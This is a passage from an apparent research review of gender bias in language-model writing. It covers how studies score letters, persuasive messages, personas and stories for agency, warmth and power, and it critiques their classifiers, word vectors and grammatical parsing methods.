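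The classifier labelled 78% of the sentences in human-written professor reviews agentic, compared with about 34% in GPT-3.5's reviews. Students probably don't see their professors as that much more assertive than GPT-3.5 portrays them. A likelier explanation is that students often write about exams and homework, and the classifier has to label those sentences agentic or communal too.

The forced choice also makes agency and communion exact opposites, although psychologists treat them as separate dimensions. Suppose a man's letter has six agentic sentences and four communal ones, and a woman's letter has the same ten plus two more communal sentences. Her agentic share is 50%, compared with his 60%, and her agency gap is zero, compared with his 20. She scores as less agentic even though her letter contains all the same agentic sentences. The extra praise for kindness may dilute the rest, but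 that is a different problem from leaving out her achievements. Separate counts of agentic and communal words, like those in the bedtime-story study, can distinguish between the two.

Every training sentence came from GPT-3.5, so the 91.69% measures how well the classifier recognises GPT-3.5's version of the two styles, after people had checked it. The high agreement among labellers (0.90, where 1 is perfect) also depends on GPT-3.5, because Wan and Chang counted its intended label as one of the ratings. The classifier may do worse on student slang or a newer model's prose. Defining agentic as achievement-oriented also makes it impossible to separate ability from assertiveness.

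A strength of the design is that each original sentence had both an agentic and a communal version. Sentences about men should therefore be about equally common under the two labels, so the classifier is unlikely to learn "he" itself as a sign of agency. Human-written posts rated separately for warmth and competence, like those of Ayesh and colleagues, could help with the other problems.

### Messages to women and men

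Some recent studies use a large language model as the judge instead of training a classifier. In *Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text*, Pauli, Barrett and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models to write persuasive messages to one person and political arguments for an audience. GPT-4.1 wrote 150 requests of each kind, and the researchers turned each into a pair that differed only in whether the recipients were female or male. In one pair, the message asks a "female coworker" or a "male coworker" to swap lunch shifts.

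GPT-4o then compared the two texts in each pair on 19 qualities, including agentic and communal orientation, politeness, directness and appeals to emotion. It scored each quality from −3 to 3, depending on which text had more of it. Models used as judges sometimes favour whichever text comes first, so the researchers ran every comparison twice, in both orders:

score = ½ × (score in first order − score in reversed order).

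If the woman's message scores +2 for communion when it comes first, and the man's scores −1 when it comes first, the result is ½ × (2 + 1) = 1.5 towards the woman's message. Agency and communion have separate scores, so a message can be high on both.

Texts for women were generally more communal, affectionate, polite and emotional, and those for men more agentic, direct and logical. All the models produced significant differences of this kind. When Llama 3.3 invited a sibling to learn a language, it mentioned careers to a brother and quality time together to a sister. The overall difference was significantly larger in messages from GPT-5, released in August 2025, than in those from GPT-4.1, released four months earlier. GPT-5 mini showed broadly the same pattern when it replied in 15 other languages.

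Pauli and colleagues used Llama 3.3's texts to check the judge more thoroughly than most researchers do. A second judge from a different company ranked the 19 differences similarly, with correlations of 0.85 for messages and 0.81 for arguments. Across many pairs, people also chose the women's texts as warmer and the men's as more practical significantly more often than the reverse, but their agreement on individual pairs was very low, starting at 0.09 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

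In another check, the researchers replaced words such as "woman" and "man" with neutral ones and had GPT-4o score the texts again. The rank correlation with the original results was about 0.99, which they take to mean that gendered words had not affected its scores. The 19 differences did keep nearly the same order, but the correlation would be just as high if every difference had shrunk by half. The sizes are also uncertain because the researchers told GPT-4o to avoid scores of zero where possible and to pick a side even if the difference was minor. Arbitrary choices should cancel out over many pairs, so this instruction probably doesn't explain the consistent direction of the differences.

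The requests also encouraged the models to adapt to the recipient. The instructions described the model as a skilled rhetorician who "knows how to persuade different target groups", and the political requests asked it to target a female or male audience. Apparently because of this, GPT-5 refused 77% of the political requests and Claude Opus 4.1 refused 43%, so the researchers left both out of the political analysis, along with GPT-5 mini. The personal messages are better evidence of what a model does by default, since they mention gender only in passing. But they still show how a model addresses women and men, which could differ from how it describes them.

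### Letters and essays from newer models

There is much less evidence from newer models for texts about women and men, and the evidence from GPT-3.5 was not entirely consistent. *What's in a Name?* (Kaplan, Palitsky and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-3.5 to generate 1,400 letters from 200 names and six bare requests. For four of the six requests, letters for female names contained more communal or doubt-raising language. Agentic language was more common for female names with some requests and for male names with others.

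Mao, Glenn and colleagues (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Show Gender Bias When Drafting Letters of Recommendation*, tested ChatGPT-5.0 in October 2025. They described 30 applicants for training in orthopaedic surgery, each once as Hannah and once as Eric. Agentic words made up 2.11% of Hannah's letters and 2.15% of Eric's, and communal words made up 0.86% and 0.88%. Neither difference was significant. When the applicant was called Alex and only the pronouns changed, the women's letters had more "prosocial" words, such as "loyal" and "dependable" (3.27% against 2.79%). This difference could be real, but the researchers tested about 30 categories in each experiment, and one or two would usually reach significance by chance.

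Mao and colleagues' null result doesn't show that the earlier gap has disappeared. With 30 pairs, they could reliably detect only effects of about 0.53 standard deviations or more. If the true effect were 0.27, a study of this size would detect it only about 30% of the time.

Hossain, Rabbi and colleagues (2026), in *Contaminated Collaboration*, used the LABE classifier on career plans that Llama 3.3 wrote for imaginary graduates. They used four biographies, each with two agentic and two communal experiences, and changed only the names and pronouns. They also instructed the model not to be biased. On average, 61.0% of the sentences were agentic in plans for men and 59.1% in plans for women. With 400 plans for each gender, the 1.9-point difference was not statistically significant. But it is almost as large as the 2.3-point difference in the biography-based letters of 2023, so the lack of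 significance may reflect the smaller sample more than a fairer model.

The same study compared 40 career plans that students wrote without AI. The difference between genders was 11.7 points, which was barely significant. The students' *t* of 2.09 was not much above the model's 1.62, but their effect size was 0.66, compared with 0.12 for the model. The students may be considerably more biased than the model, though with 20 plans for each gender, the true gender difference in their plans could be as small as about one point.

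*Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, a 2026 study, found no broad gender difference in agentic or communal words in German résumés written by language models. Résumés consist largely of jobs and dates, so they seem to leave less room for gendered praise than letters do. A model that writes fair résumés could therefore still describe men and women differently in letters.

The early pattern has therefore held up in messages to women and men, at least in models released up to 2025. In letters and career plans about them, the differences in newer studies are small or undetectable, but the studies are too limited to tell a small bias from none. A researcher comparing independent letters would need about 215 for each gender to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect size of 0.27.

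## Scoring characters with word vectors

Researchers can use word vectors to score almost any word in a story, including words missing from a word list. For example, if the list contains only "brave" and "bold", they can still score "plucky", used of a heroine, by how close its vector is to the vectors of those two words. Much of the evidence on whether models copy or exaggerate human stereotypes in fiction comes from scores of this kind.

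### How the arithmetic works

A program learns word vectors from a large collection of text, adjusting the numbers until words that occur in similar contexts have similar vectors. Real vectors often contain 100 to 300 numbers, but two are enough to show the method. Suppose the vector for "strong" is (4, 3) and the vector for "fierce" is (3, 1). The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity:

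cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a*₁*b*₁ + *a*₂*b*₂) / (|*a*| × |*b*|).

Here |*a*| is the length of the vector, which is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. "Strong" has a length of 5 and "fierce" a length of about 3.16, so their similarity is

(4 × 3 + 3 × 1) / (5 × 3.16) = 0.95.

A similarity of 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means that they are at right angles.

Words with opposite meanings can have similar vectors. If "weak" is (3, 4), its similarity to "strong" is 24 / 25, or 0.96, which is higher than that of "fierce". Real vectors have this problem too, because people use opposites in the same contexts, such as "a strong leader" and "a weak leader". Researchers therefore subtract the vector for "weak" from the vector for "strong" to get an axis that runs from weak to strong, in this case (4, 3) − (3, 4) = (1, −1), and compare other words with the axis.

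| Word | Vector | Similarity to "strong" | Similarity to "weak" | Similarity to the axis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fierce | (3, 1) | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.45 |
| meek | (1, 3) | 0.82 | 0.95 | −0.45 |

By closeness to "strong" alone, a meek character would seem nearly as powerful as a fierce one. On the axis, they get opposite scores. In practice, researchers average many words at each end:

score(*x*) = cos(*x*, mean of strong words − mean of weak words).

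A warmth axis works the same way, with words such as "friendly" and "honest" at one end and "cold" and "dishonest" at the other. Fraser and colleagues built axes for warmth and competence and tested them on 3,159 words from the lists of Nicolas and Bai. The best set of vectors put 85% of the warmth words and 86% of the competence words at the correct end, while vectors trained on Twitter scored 73% and 74%. The 85% is less impressive than it looks because about 70% of the warmth words in the full lists are cold, so a program that called every word cold would probably have done nearly as well on warmth as the Twitter vectors.

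In *The GPT-WritingPrompts Dataset*, Huang, Vishnubhotla and Rudzicz (2024) measured how much the axis helps. They used vectors to predict people's ratings of words for dominance, meaning how powerful or in control a word suggests someone is. The axis scores had a rank correlation of 0.76 with the human ratings, compared with 0.34 for average similarity to high-dominance words. For valence, or pleasantness, the figures were 0.79 and 0.35.

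### Testing the vectors themselves

The word embedding association test (WEAT) applies similar arithmetic to word vectors without using a story. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan introduced it in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (2017). They adapted it from the Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly people respond to pairings of words.

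Suppose a researcher wants to know whether male words lie closer to agency words, and female words to communion words. As *Local Contrastive Editing of Gender Stereotypes* (2024) sets out the formula, each gendered word *w* gets a score

*s*(*w*) = average similarity to agency words − average similarity to communion words,

and the effect size is

[mean *s*(male words) − mean *s*(female words)] / standard deviation of *s* over all the words.

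If "he" scores 0.06, "man" 0.04, "she" −0.03 and "woman" −0.05, the means are 0.05 and −0.04. The standard deviation of the four scores is about 0.053, so the effect size is 0.09 / 0.053, or 1.7. This is a large value, but it would be the same if every score were ten times smaller. The effect size measures how cleanly the two groups of words separate and is a poor guide to how strong the associations are.

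A permutation test then checks whether the result could be due to chance by dividing the same words into two groups in every possible way. Four words allow only six divisions, so even the perfect separation in this example would arise by chance one time in six, which is why real tests need longer lists.

Caliskan and colleagues found that vectors trained on ordinary web text reproduced a range of biases that psychologists had measured in people. *The Geometry of Distributed Representations* (2020) recounts, for example, that career words lay closer to male names and family words to female names. The sizes of such results are doubtful. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) cites a proof that WEAT systematically overestimates bias, and *The BIAS Detection Framework* (2024) warns that an effect may be an artefact of how the vectors are spread out. But the direction of the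 bias matters for anyone who scores stories with word vectors, because the vectors' own gender associations can affect the scores.

### Stories from GPT-3 and GPT-2

In *Gender and Representation Bias in GPT-3 Generated Stories*, Lucy and Bamman (2021) picked ten sentences about each of 2,154 main characters from 402 books of contemporary fiction. They had GPT-3, a model from 2020, continue each sentence five times. For comparison, they used the passages that followed the same sentences in the books. They then scored the adjectives and verbs attached to each main character for appearance, intellect and power.

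Female characters scored higher on appearance and lower on power than male characters in both the books and GPT-3's stories, and the gaps were similar in size. Female characters usually scored slightly higher on intellect than male characters.

The opening sentences might explain some of this, since a sentence about a female character may come from a different kind of book. Lucy and Bamman therefore formed pairs from 7,334 stories. Both stories in a pair continued the same opening sentence, which had no gendered pronouns, but GPT-3 used "she" for the character in one and "he" in the other. The gaps in appearance and power persisted, while the gap in intellect was no longer significant. This is strong evidence that the opening alone did not cause the gaps in appearance and power. However, GPT-3 may have produced "she" after it had begun to write about a family, so the comparison doesn't show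 whether the pronoun or the topic came first.

Lucy and Bamman also tried openings in which the character does something powerful. These openings did not noticeably raise power scores, and female characters in these stories still scored below the average for male characters in general.

Adjectives and verbs can miss what a reader would infer, such as Ruth's kindness in sitting with sick neighbours. In *Uncovering Implicit Gender Bias in Narratives through Commonsense Inference*, Huang, Brahman and colleagues (2021) used a program called COMeT to supply such inferences. Given a sentence about someone who makes spaghetti for a boyfriend, COMeT might produce "friendly". The researchers trained GPT-2 further on very short stories about everyday life, had it write 9,796 more from titles, and compared these with human stories with the same titles.

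In stories by both GPT-2 and people, male protagonists scored higher on intellect and female protagonists scored higher on appearance. The appearance gap was larger in GPT-2's stories, which also had a smaller share of female protagonists (36% of those with a clear gender, compared with 42% in the human stories). Both results suggest that GPT-2 somewhat exaggerated the gender imbalances in human stories, even though it had learned from stories of the same kind.

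Huang, Brahman and colleagues replaced names and pronouns with neutral labels before running COMeT, but they acknowledge that the program may still add gender bias. As further evidence of bias, they trained a classifier to guess the protagonist's gender from COMeT's inferences, and it was right 68% of the time. This is weak support, because about 64% of GPT-2's gendered protagonists were male, and if the test stories had the same mix, always guessing "male" would have been right almost as often.

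### Copying or amplifying

The largest comparison is by Huang, Vishnubhotla and Rudzicz. They started with 97,223 story ideas from a Reddit writing forum and 272,600 stories that forum users had written in response. They had GPT-3.5 write 206,226 stories from the same ideas, with instructions to write for Reddit readers. They treated the most frequently mentioned character in each story as the protagonist, inferred that character's traits with COMeT, and scored them on six dimensions.

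The table shows the average score for female protagonists minus the average for male ones. The unit is one standard deviation across all the stories, human and generated.

| Dimension | Gap in human stories | Gap in GPT-3.5 stories |
|---|---|---|
| Valence (pleasantness) | +0.05 | +0.13 |
| Arousal (how active or excited) | −0.08 | −0.13 |
| Dominance | −0.06 | −0.08 |
| Power | −0.07 | −0.15 |
| Appearance | +0.14 | +0.20 |
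| Intellect | −0.04 | −0.07 |

GPT-3.5 reproduced the direction of the human gap in every row, and the gap was larger in its stories each time. The researchers describe the two sets of biases as similar and did not test whether the model's were reliably larger. Chance is unlikely to explain the doubled gap for power, given so many stories, but the two figures for dominance are too close to tell whether the gaps really differ.

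GPT-3.5's stories also varied less than the human ones. The standard deviation for valence was 0.70 in its stories about women and 1.02 in people's. A gap of a given size separates women from men more clearly when the stories within each group vary less. Relative to the variation in each set of stories, GPT-3.5's gaps were between 1.7 and 3.7 times as large as the human ones. Whether a model amplifies a stereotype, and by how much, therefore depends partly on whether the gap is measured in raw scores or relative to this variation.

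The larger gaps may also arise because GPT-3.5 usually kept the gender mentioned in a story idea, while human writers changed it more often. Its female protagonists may therefore have come mostly from ideas that were already about women, such as a princess in a tower. Comparing stories within each idea, as with Lucy and Bamman's pairs, would remove this difference. On this evidence, copying is well established and amplification is plausible. Wan and Chang's comparison of biographies and reviews likewise gave no single answer.

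On every dimension except intellect, the gap between female and male characters was less than half the gap between GPT-3.5 and the human writers from Reddit. On dominance, which reflects how much control a character has, GPT-3.5's heroines averaged 0.37 and the human writers' heroes averaged −0.47.

None of the six dimensions measures warmth. Valence is the closest, but pleasant words such as "happy" and "lucky" don't mean that someone is kind. The intellect score has no low end and measures how much a story has to do with intellect, so a character whom everyone calls stupid could score high.

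### Retelling Pygmalion

A model can also copy one part of a human pattern and change another. In *Experimental narratives*, Beguš (2023) asked people and models to continue a two-sentence story in which a human creates an artificial human, and then the creator or someone else falls in love with it. The plot comes from the Greek myth of Pygmalion, in which a man loves the woman he has made. Beguš collected 250 stories from online workers in 2019, before they had access to chatbots, and 80 from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023. She compared the two sets by counting and close reading, without word vectors.

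The models cast a woman as the creator in about a quarter of their stories, compared with 10% of the stories written by people. Most of the difference came from GPT-4, which had 21 female creators in 40 stories. The creators' personalities hardly depended on gender. Nearly all of them were brilliant, obsessive inventors, and a character's role in the plot mattered more than gender did.

The descriptions of female and male artificial humans were less alike. The models mentioned intelligence 21 times for each gender, but they mentioned beauty 19 times for female artificial humans and 3 times for male ones, grace 8 times and 2 times, and kindness 6 times and 2 times. Because there were more female artificial humans, intelligence came up slightly more often per male one. The counts for kindness are too small to support a conclusion, but the difference in beauty is hard to dismiss. In the stories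 written by people, Beguš found little difference between the words for female and male artificial humans, apart from "beautiful" and "handsome". The models may therefore have described characters more traditionally than people did, although they cast them less traditionally. The comparison of descriptions is rough because the finding for the human stories rests on a visual comparison of common words.

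### Personas in English and Hindi

In *Personality Shapes Gender Bias in Persona-Conditioned LLM Narratives Across English and Hindi*, Kumar, Gautam and colleagues (2026) studied newer models and scored whole sentences rather than individual words. They told models to adopt the persona of a worker in India and write a paragraph of six to eight sentences for the job, such as a nurse's patient report or a carpenter's furniture plan.

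The researchers varied the persona's gender, occupation and personality. They chose 25 occupations that people associate with men and 25 that people associate with women. The nine personality traits included the "Dark Triad" of Machiavellianism (a tendency to manipulate others), narcissism and psychopathy. The other six came from HEXACO, a standard personality model, and included agreeableness and openness to experience. Each trait had a high and a low version. There were also prompts with no personality, for a man, a woman and someone of unstated gender. With two languages, this gives

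(2 genders × 18 personalities + 3 without personality) × 50 occupations × 2 languages = 3,900

texts per model, or 23,400 for the six models. The models ranged from GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek-R1 to Gemma 3 1B, a very small one.

To score the texts, Kumar and colleagues compiled about 200 stereotypically male words and about as many female ones, translated them into Hindi, and put them into short sentences such as "This is ___". A program converted every sentence into a vector. The average vector of the male sentences served as the male reference point, and that of the female sentences as the female one. A sentence in a generated text then got the score

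cos(sentence, male point) − cos(sentence, female point),

which is positive if the sentence lies closer to the male point. The score for the whole text was that of its most extreme sentence, in either direction.

The researchers analysed the scores with a linear regression:

score = constant + gender + personality + language + occupation type + model + error.

Each term estimates how much a text's score changes when, for instance, the persona is male instead of having no stated gender, after allowing for the other terms. Male personas raised the score more than female personas lowered it. Machiavellianism, psychopathy, agreeableness, honesty–humility and conscientiousness moved texts towards the male point. Openness and emotionality moved them towards the female point. Several of these effects were larger than the effect of gender, and they were weaker in Hindi than in English.

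When no personality was specified, Hindi texts leaned male more often than English ones for five of the six models. For GPT-5 nano, 77% of Hindi texts and 57% of English texts leaned male. Adding a personality raised the male-leaning share for every model in both languages, but many of the increases were small enough that they could be due to chance, since each baseline share comes from only 150 texts. Without a personality, only 33% of Gemma's English texts and 39% of Falcon-Mamba's leaned male, which contradicts Kumar and colleagues' statement that all the models leaned male in this condition.

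### What the persona scores measure

Kumar and colleagues conclude that Dark Triad traits amplify gender stereotypes. Their averages for male personas cast doubt on this, because the opposites of those traits had much the same effect. The table averages the published English scores over the six models.

| Trait | Persona high in the trait | Persona low in the trait |
|---|---|---|
| Psychopathy | 0.015 | 0.022 |
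| Machiavellianism | 0.019 | 0.022 |
| Honesty–humility | 0.014 | 0.015 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.022 | −0.007 |
| Openness | −0.022 | 0.010 |

A man the prompt described as self-controlled and considerate scored as more male than one it described as reckless and cruel. The wording may explain this, because both descriptions of psychopathy mention aggression, risk and social rules, and a vector can reflect a sentence's topic without reflecting whether the writer is for or against it. Openness does behave like a trait, but wording may contribute there too, since its description mentions art and imagination, and the Hindi list of female words includes art, poetry and dance.

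"Amplify" is also inaccurate for the women's texts, which are half of the total. A more male score makes a man's text more stereotypical, but it moves a woman's text away from the stereotype of women. The personality effects went in the same direction for both genders, so the conclusion could apply to the men's texts at most.

The word lists are a larger problem for measuring warmth and agency. They mix traits with occupations, family roles and objects. The English male list includes "ambitious" and "brave", but also "waiter", "compassionate" and "feeble". The female list includes "gentle" and "kindly", but also "policewoman" and "diabetic". "Fight", "help" and "protect" are on both lists. A text can therefore score as female because it is warm, mentions a wife or is about cooking.

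Some words also mark gender grammatically. The English female list includes "she", and many Hindi verbs on the lists have masculine or feminine endings. A woman writing in Hindi uses the feminine endings whatever her personality. Part of the difference between male and female personas could therefore reflect correct grammar.

Scoring a text by its most extreme sentence ignores all the others. Suppose six sentences score 0.02 and one scores −0.03. The average is about 0.013, slightly male, but the text gets −0.03 and counts as female. Kumar and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that readers probably remember the most stereotyped sentence. They found that the extreme sentence agreed in direction with the average in 87% of texts and with the median in 77%. Even if the measures agreed on the direction of every text, the regression could still give different effects.

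The researchers chose their program for producing sentence vectors partly because it separated male-leaning and female-leaning texts more clearly than another program they tried. It may also be better suited to Hindi, as they argue, but choosing a measure this way tends to make effects look larger.

Three people then compared 100 pairs of texts, 50 in each language. Both texts in a pair had the same gender and occupation, but only one came from a prompt that included a personality. The majority judged that text more gender-stereotyped in 66% of the English pairs and 72% of the Hindi pairs. With 50 pairs per language, the margin of error is about plus or minus 13 percentage points, so both results are probably better than chance.

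This supports the claim that personality prompts make texts seem more stereotyped. It is much weaker support for the score, because it doesn't show that people picked the text with the more extreme score. The raters also didn't judge whether a text leaned male or female, which the sign of the score is supposed to show. They had to choose one text even if neither was stereotyped, and a character with no personality gives them little to object to. Two practice examples may also have influenced them. These taught the raters to count social withdrawal as a gender stereotype, in a male bus conductor in one example and a female data entry operator in the other.

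Reading the texts reveals contrasts that a single score does not capture. Gemma wrote as a male and a female engineer, both high in emotionality. The man was excited about a building that would prove his genius, while the woman worried about safety and disaster. Llama 3.3 wrote as a male and a female domestic worker, both high in psychopathy. The woman secretly planned to spoil the family's food, while the man openly ordered a meal at their expense. The researchers selected these two pairs, so the examples illustrate a possible pattern but do not show how common it is.

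### When the vectors supply the stereotype

Word-vector scores can create a gender difference that the story does not contain. The vectors come from human writing, in which nurses are usually women and women are often described as gentle. *Attesting Biases and Discrimination using Language Semantics* (2019) reports that Caliskan and colleagues compared US labour statistics with how close occupation words are to female names, and concluded that text contains real-world associations as well as stereotypes. "Nurse" may therefore be close to feminine words, and perhaps to weak ones, before any model writes about a nurse.

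Suppose "nurse" scores −0.1 on a power axis, "mechanic" 0.1 and "overruled" 0.4. In one story a nurse overruled the manager, and in another a mechanic did. Averaging each character's noun and verb gives the nurse 0.15 and the mechanic 0.25, although both did the same thing. If a model makes its nurses female and its mechanics male, the women will seem less powerful.

Matching by occupation removes this error. In the persona study, every job had as many male personas as female ones, so the vector for "nurse" affected both equally. Matching does not help with words that models use mainly for one gender. If human writers often put "skirt" near "delicate", mentioning a heroine's skirt may lower her power score even when her actions are powerful.

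Researchers have tried to limit the problem in other ways. Fraser and colleagues removed words that name demographic groups, such as "black" and "white", because the vectors for such words are vulnerable to bias. Lucy and Bamman scored only adjectives and verbs, which excludes nouns such as "nurse" and "skirt". But they trained their vectors on the same books and stories they were studying. If women in those texts often "whispered" and were often weak, the vector for "whispered" would move towards the weak end of the axis, and every woman who whispered would score lower.

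Comparisons between human and model stories are less vulnerable to bias in the vectors, provided both are scored with the same ones. The measured dominance gap in the Reddit stories is 0.06 for the human stories and 0.08 for the model's. If the vectors added 0.04 to both, the true gaps would be 0.02 and 0.04. The model's gap would still be larger by 0.02, but it would be twice the human gap instead of a third larger. An estimate of how many times a model amplifies a stereotype is therefore less secure than a finding that its gap is larger.

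The name-and-pronoun swap suggested earlier for trait extractors would also test the word vectors, since any change in a story's score would come from the vectors. In Hindi, the test would also require changing the verb endings, and it would show how much of a persona's score came from grammar alone.

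## Who acts on whom in the story

The hero is a woman in "She rescued him" and a man in "He rescued her", but a dictionary gives both sentences the same agency score because each contains one feminine pronoun, one masculine pronoun and one word for a bold deed. Whole-story counts like those of Muthukumarana and colleagues would also score them the same. The problem is clearer with names, since "Ruth rescued Daniel" and "Daniel rescued Ruth" contain the same three words. Dominance scores from word vectors have the same problem unless a program first identifies which character each verb belongs to.

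### From a sentence to an actor and a target

Researchers do this with a series of programs that analyse grammar. Here is an invented example of three sentences.

> Ruth could swim, but Anna could not. She pulled Daniel out of the river. He thanked her.

One program finds the characters Ruth, Anna and Daniel. Another links each pronoun to a character, a task called coreference resolution. It should link "She" and "her" to Ruth, because Anna can't swim. A parser then identifies grammatical roles, such as "She" as the subject of "pulled" and "Daniel" as its object. Together, these steps show that Ruth pulled Daniel and Daniel thanked Ruth. The story's first sentence adds no actions, because nobody in it acts on anyone else. Passive sentences need an extra rule, since Daniel is the grammatical subject of "Daniel was rescued by Ruth" but Ruth does the rescuing.

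If the program links "She" and "her" to the nearest woman's name, Anna becomes the rescuer and Ruth does nothing in her own story. The total for women stays the same, so this mistake would not affect a comparison of all female characters with all male ones, but it would distort a comparison of main characters. Chen and colleagues relied on names instead of pronouns partly to avoid this kind of confusion and partly because some narrators are only ever called "I".

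### What a verb implies about each side

If every action counts equally, Ruth and Daniel tie with one each, even though Daniel was drowning. *Connotation Frames of Power and Agency in Modern Films* (Sap, Prasetio and colleagues, 2017) also records what each verb implies about the people involved. Online workers labelled 1,700 verbs for power, meaning which of the two people has authority over the other, and 2,000 for agency, meaning how decisive the actor seems. Three workers judged each verb, with letters in place of people ("X rescued Y") so that gender could not influence them. For example, "implore" gives power to the person being implored, and "wait" implies low agency.

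A character can have high agency but less power than the character they act on. *Contextual Affective Analysis* (2019) gives the example "She amuses him", in which she has high agency but he has more power.

Researchers later converted the labels to +1s and −1s, which makes them look more reliable than they are. Agreement between workers was low, at 0.34 out of 1 for power and 0.27 for agency. Workers mostly disagreed about whether a verb was neutral, and rarely gave the same verb opposite labels.

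Sap and colleagues tested the labels on 772 film scripts. In the narration, male characters did more high-agency things and more often had power over others, while female characters did more low-agency things, even after controlling for how many words each character had. Each rise of one standard deviation in high-agency verbs was associated with about 61% lower odds that the character was a woman. There was no significant gender difference in verbs that hand power to the other person.

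*Riveter* (Antoniak, Field and colleagues, 2023) presents free software that performs all these steps on English text and scores each verb +1, 0 or −1 for its subject and for its object. In its verb list, a person who is thanked gains power. If a person who pulls someone else also gains power, Ruth gets +1 twice and Daniel gets −1 twice. The pronoun mistake would give Ruth's points to Anna.

To check Riveter, Antoniak and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write stories about unequal pairs, such as a doctor and a patient. In 85 stories, the characters in the stronger role averaged 0.265 for power and those in the weaker role 0.036. Riveter can therefore detect an obvious difference on average, but its scores for a single story can be odd. In one story, an interviewer called Paul thanked a candidate called Emily and wished her luck, and Riveter scored both verbs as giving Emily more power. Antoniak and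 colleagues accept this reading as correct, but it seems doubtful, since Paul presumably still decides who gets the job. Such cases could distort a gender comparison, because Riveter would score female characters as weaker when a model had only made them more polite.

Neugarten (2025), in *Using Riveter to map gendered power dynamics in Hades/Persephone fan fiction*, independently checked Riveter's scores for one 551-word story by hand and judged 89% of the agency scores correct but only 57% of the power scores. Riveter treated every "you" as the same character, although the word referred to different people. In a couple's dialogue, this can attribute a woman's actions to a man. It also scored "He shakes his head" as a man exerting power over his own head. Neugarten chose the story because its power relations depend on metaphor and allusion, so Riveter would probably do better on plainer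 prose. Short texts should also help, since pronoun linking gets worse as a story gets longer.

### The agency gap in published fiction

The best evidence on how human authors distribute action comes from Stuhler (2024), in *The gender agency gap in fiction writing (1850 to 2010)*, which covers 87,531 works held by American university libraries. Stuhler used simple grammar instead of verb labels. In "A kisses B", A has agency in relation to B, and the same goes for "A asks B" and "A believes B". Only pairs of characters who exchange at least five actions count, which left 568,302 relationships between a man and a woman. For each, the surplus of male agency is

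surplus = 100 × (his actions − her actions) / all actions between them.

In Virginia Woolf's *The Years*, Eleanor performs eight of the ten actions between her and her brother Martin, so the pair's surplus is 100 × (2 − 8) / 10 = −60.

On average, male characters performed 53.6% of the actions between men and women, and female characters 46.4%. The typical relationship contains about 15 actions, so the man acts eight times and the woman seven. Few readers would notice this difference in a single couple. The imbalance in which characters have relationships at all is much larger. Actions between two men made up 38.9% of the average book's total, and actions between two women only 11.4%.

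The gap nearly halved between 1850 and 2010, but not steadily. It narrowed in the late nineteenth century, then widened again, and women had less agency in the 1950s and 1960s than in any other decades of the twentieth century. The gap narrowed again from the 1970s, reaching around 5 points in about 1990, and then stopped narrowing. Researchers testing whether a model exaggerates the human pattern therefore must choose which decade's fiction to compare it with.

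Male and female writers both gave male characters more of the action, but in some periods the gap was about three times as large in men's books. Part of this difference arises because men write more about men, and important characters tend to act more. With characters' importance held constant, the gap was still 1.7 points larger in men's books. Writers whom reading lists identify as feminist had an average gap of only 0.6 points, but they varied so much that the evidence for a difference is barely significant. Across all the books, male characters' greater importance explained less than a fifth of the gap.

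The balance between men and women also varies by type of action. In the mid-nineteenth century, men performed about three physical actions for every two by women. Men's share of villainy was almost as large in 2010 as in 1850. Men and women performed emotional actions, such as loving or missing someone, roughly equally often until the 1940s.

Stuhler's measure covers more than assertiveness. It counts what characters do to one another, including kind acts such as nursing, which women in fiction do far more often than men. Weighting the verbs by how much agency they imply gave very similar results. However, the measure excludes actions that involve no other character, such as a woman climbing a mountain alone. The study is therefore a good baseline for how authors divide action between characters, but it is a poor guide to how independent those characters are.

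### Events and their order

*Are Fairy Tales Fair?* (Toro Isaza, Xu and colleagues, 2023) extracts an event chain for each main character in 278 fairy tales. The chain lists, in time order, what the character does and what others do to them. The study sorts the verbs into types such as cooking, killing and helping, and uses odds ratios to compare women with men. In a check of 188 sentences, the software identified a character's gender correctly 97% of the time and their part in the event 87% of the time. It did not link "the girl" to "Cinderella", so some chains have gaps.

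Male characters accounted for 69% of the 33,577 events. Of the 257 combinations of event type and role that were common enough to test, 14% leaned significantly towards men and 11% towards women, far more than the roughly 5% expected by chance. Women did more cleaning, cooking and grooming, and men's events more often involved success, failure or aggression.

Two results contradict the stereotype. Male characters were more likely than female ones to help someone, often a mother or a person on a quest. Female characters were 6.8 times as likely to defy authority, because many tales about girls begin with one who disobeys her parents. *A Moral- and Event- Centric Inspection of Gender Bias in Fairy Tales* (2022) concluded that fairy tales consistently portray women as weak and men as powerful, which is hard to reconcile with how often female characters defy authority.

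Toro Isaza and colleagues also looked at pairs of neighbouring events. Women and men were about equally likely to gain or lose a possession, for example, but what happened just before often differed by gender. About a fifth of the pairs showed a significant difference. That figure is less reliable than the results for single events, because a quarter of the pairs occurred only five times. If male characters account for 69% of events, all five cases will involve men by chance about 16% of the time, and that would probably count as a significant difference under the study's method.

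### Stories written by language models

Few studies apply grammatical or plot measures to model-written stories, and fewer still compare women with men. Researchers still use Riveter, but often on other material, such as the encyclopedia articles in *Framing War Across Languages* (2026). Nobody appears to have run Stuhler's measure on stories written by a language model, so we don't know whether female characters in these stories act more or less than those in novels.

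The largest relevant study avoids grammar altogether. Shieh, Vassel and colleagues (2024), in *Laissez-Faire Harms*, collected 500,000 short texts from five models of 2023. Half the requests included a powerful role and a dependent one, such as a star student who mentors a struggling student, and left the model to decide who played each. The researchers then calculated

subordination ratio = group's share of dependent roles / group's share of powerful roles.

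If women made up 60% of the struggling students and 30% of the stars, their ratio would be 2. In fact, female characters were generally the stars in classroom stories but the dependent characters in workplace stories.

Ethnicity often mattered more than gender. In classroom stories, the name Sarah appeared 10,925 times as the star and 5,939 times as the struggling student, while Maria appeared 364 times as the star and 13,580 times as the struggling student. An average for all women would hide this difference. In one story by Claude 2.0, John tutors Maria, who has just arrived from Mexico, in Spanish. The study shows which characters get the powerful part, but not what they do with it, because the prompt had already set the outline of the plot.

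Other researchers read the stories closely. In *A Close Reading Approach to Gender Narrative Biases in AI-Generated Stories*, Raffini, Macori and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude for five stories each of about 500 words. They asked for five roles adapted from Vladimir Propp's study of folktales, including a dispatcher, who sends the main character on the quest.

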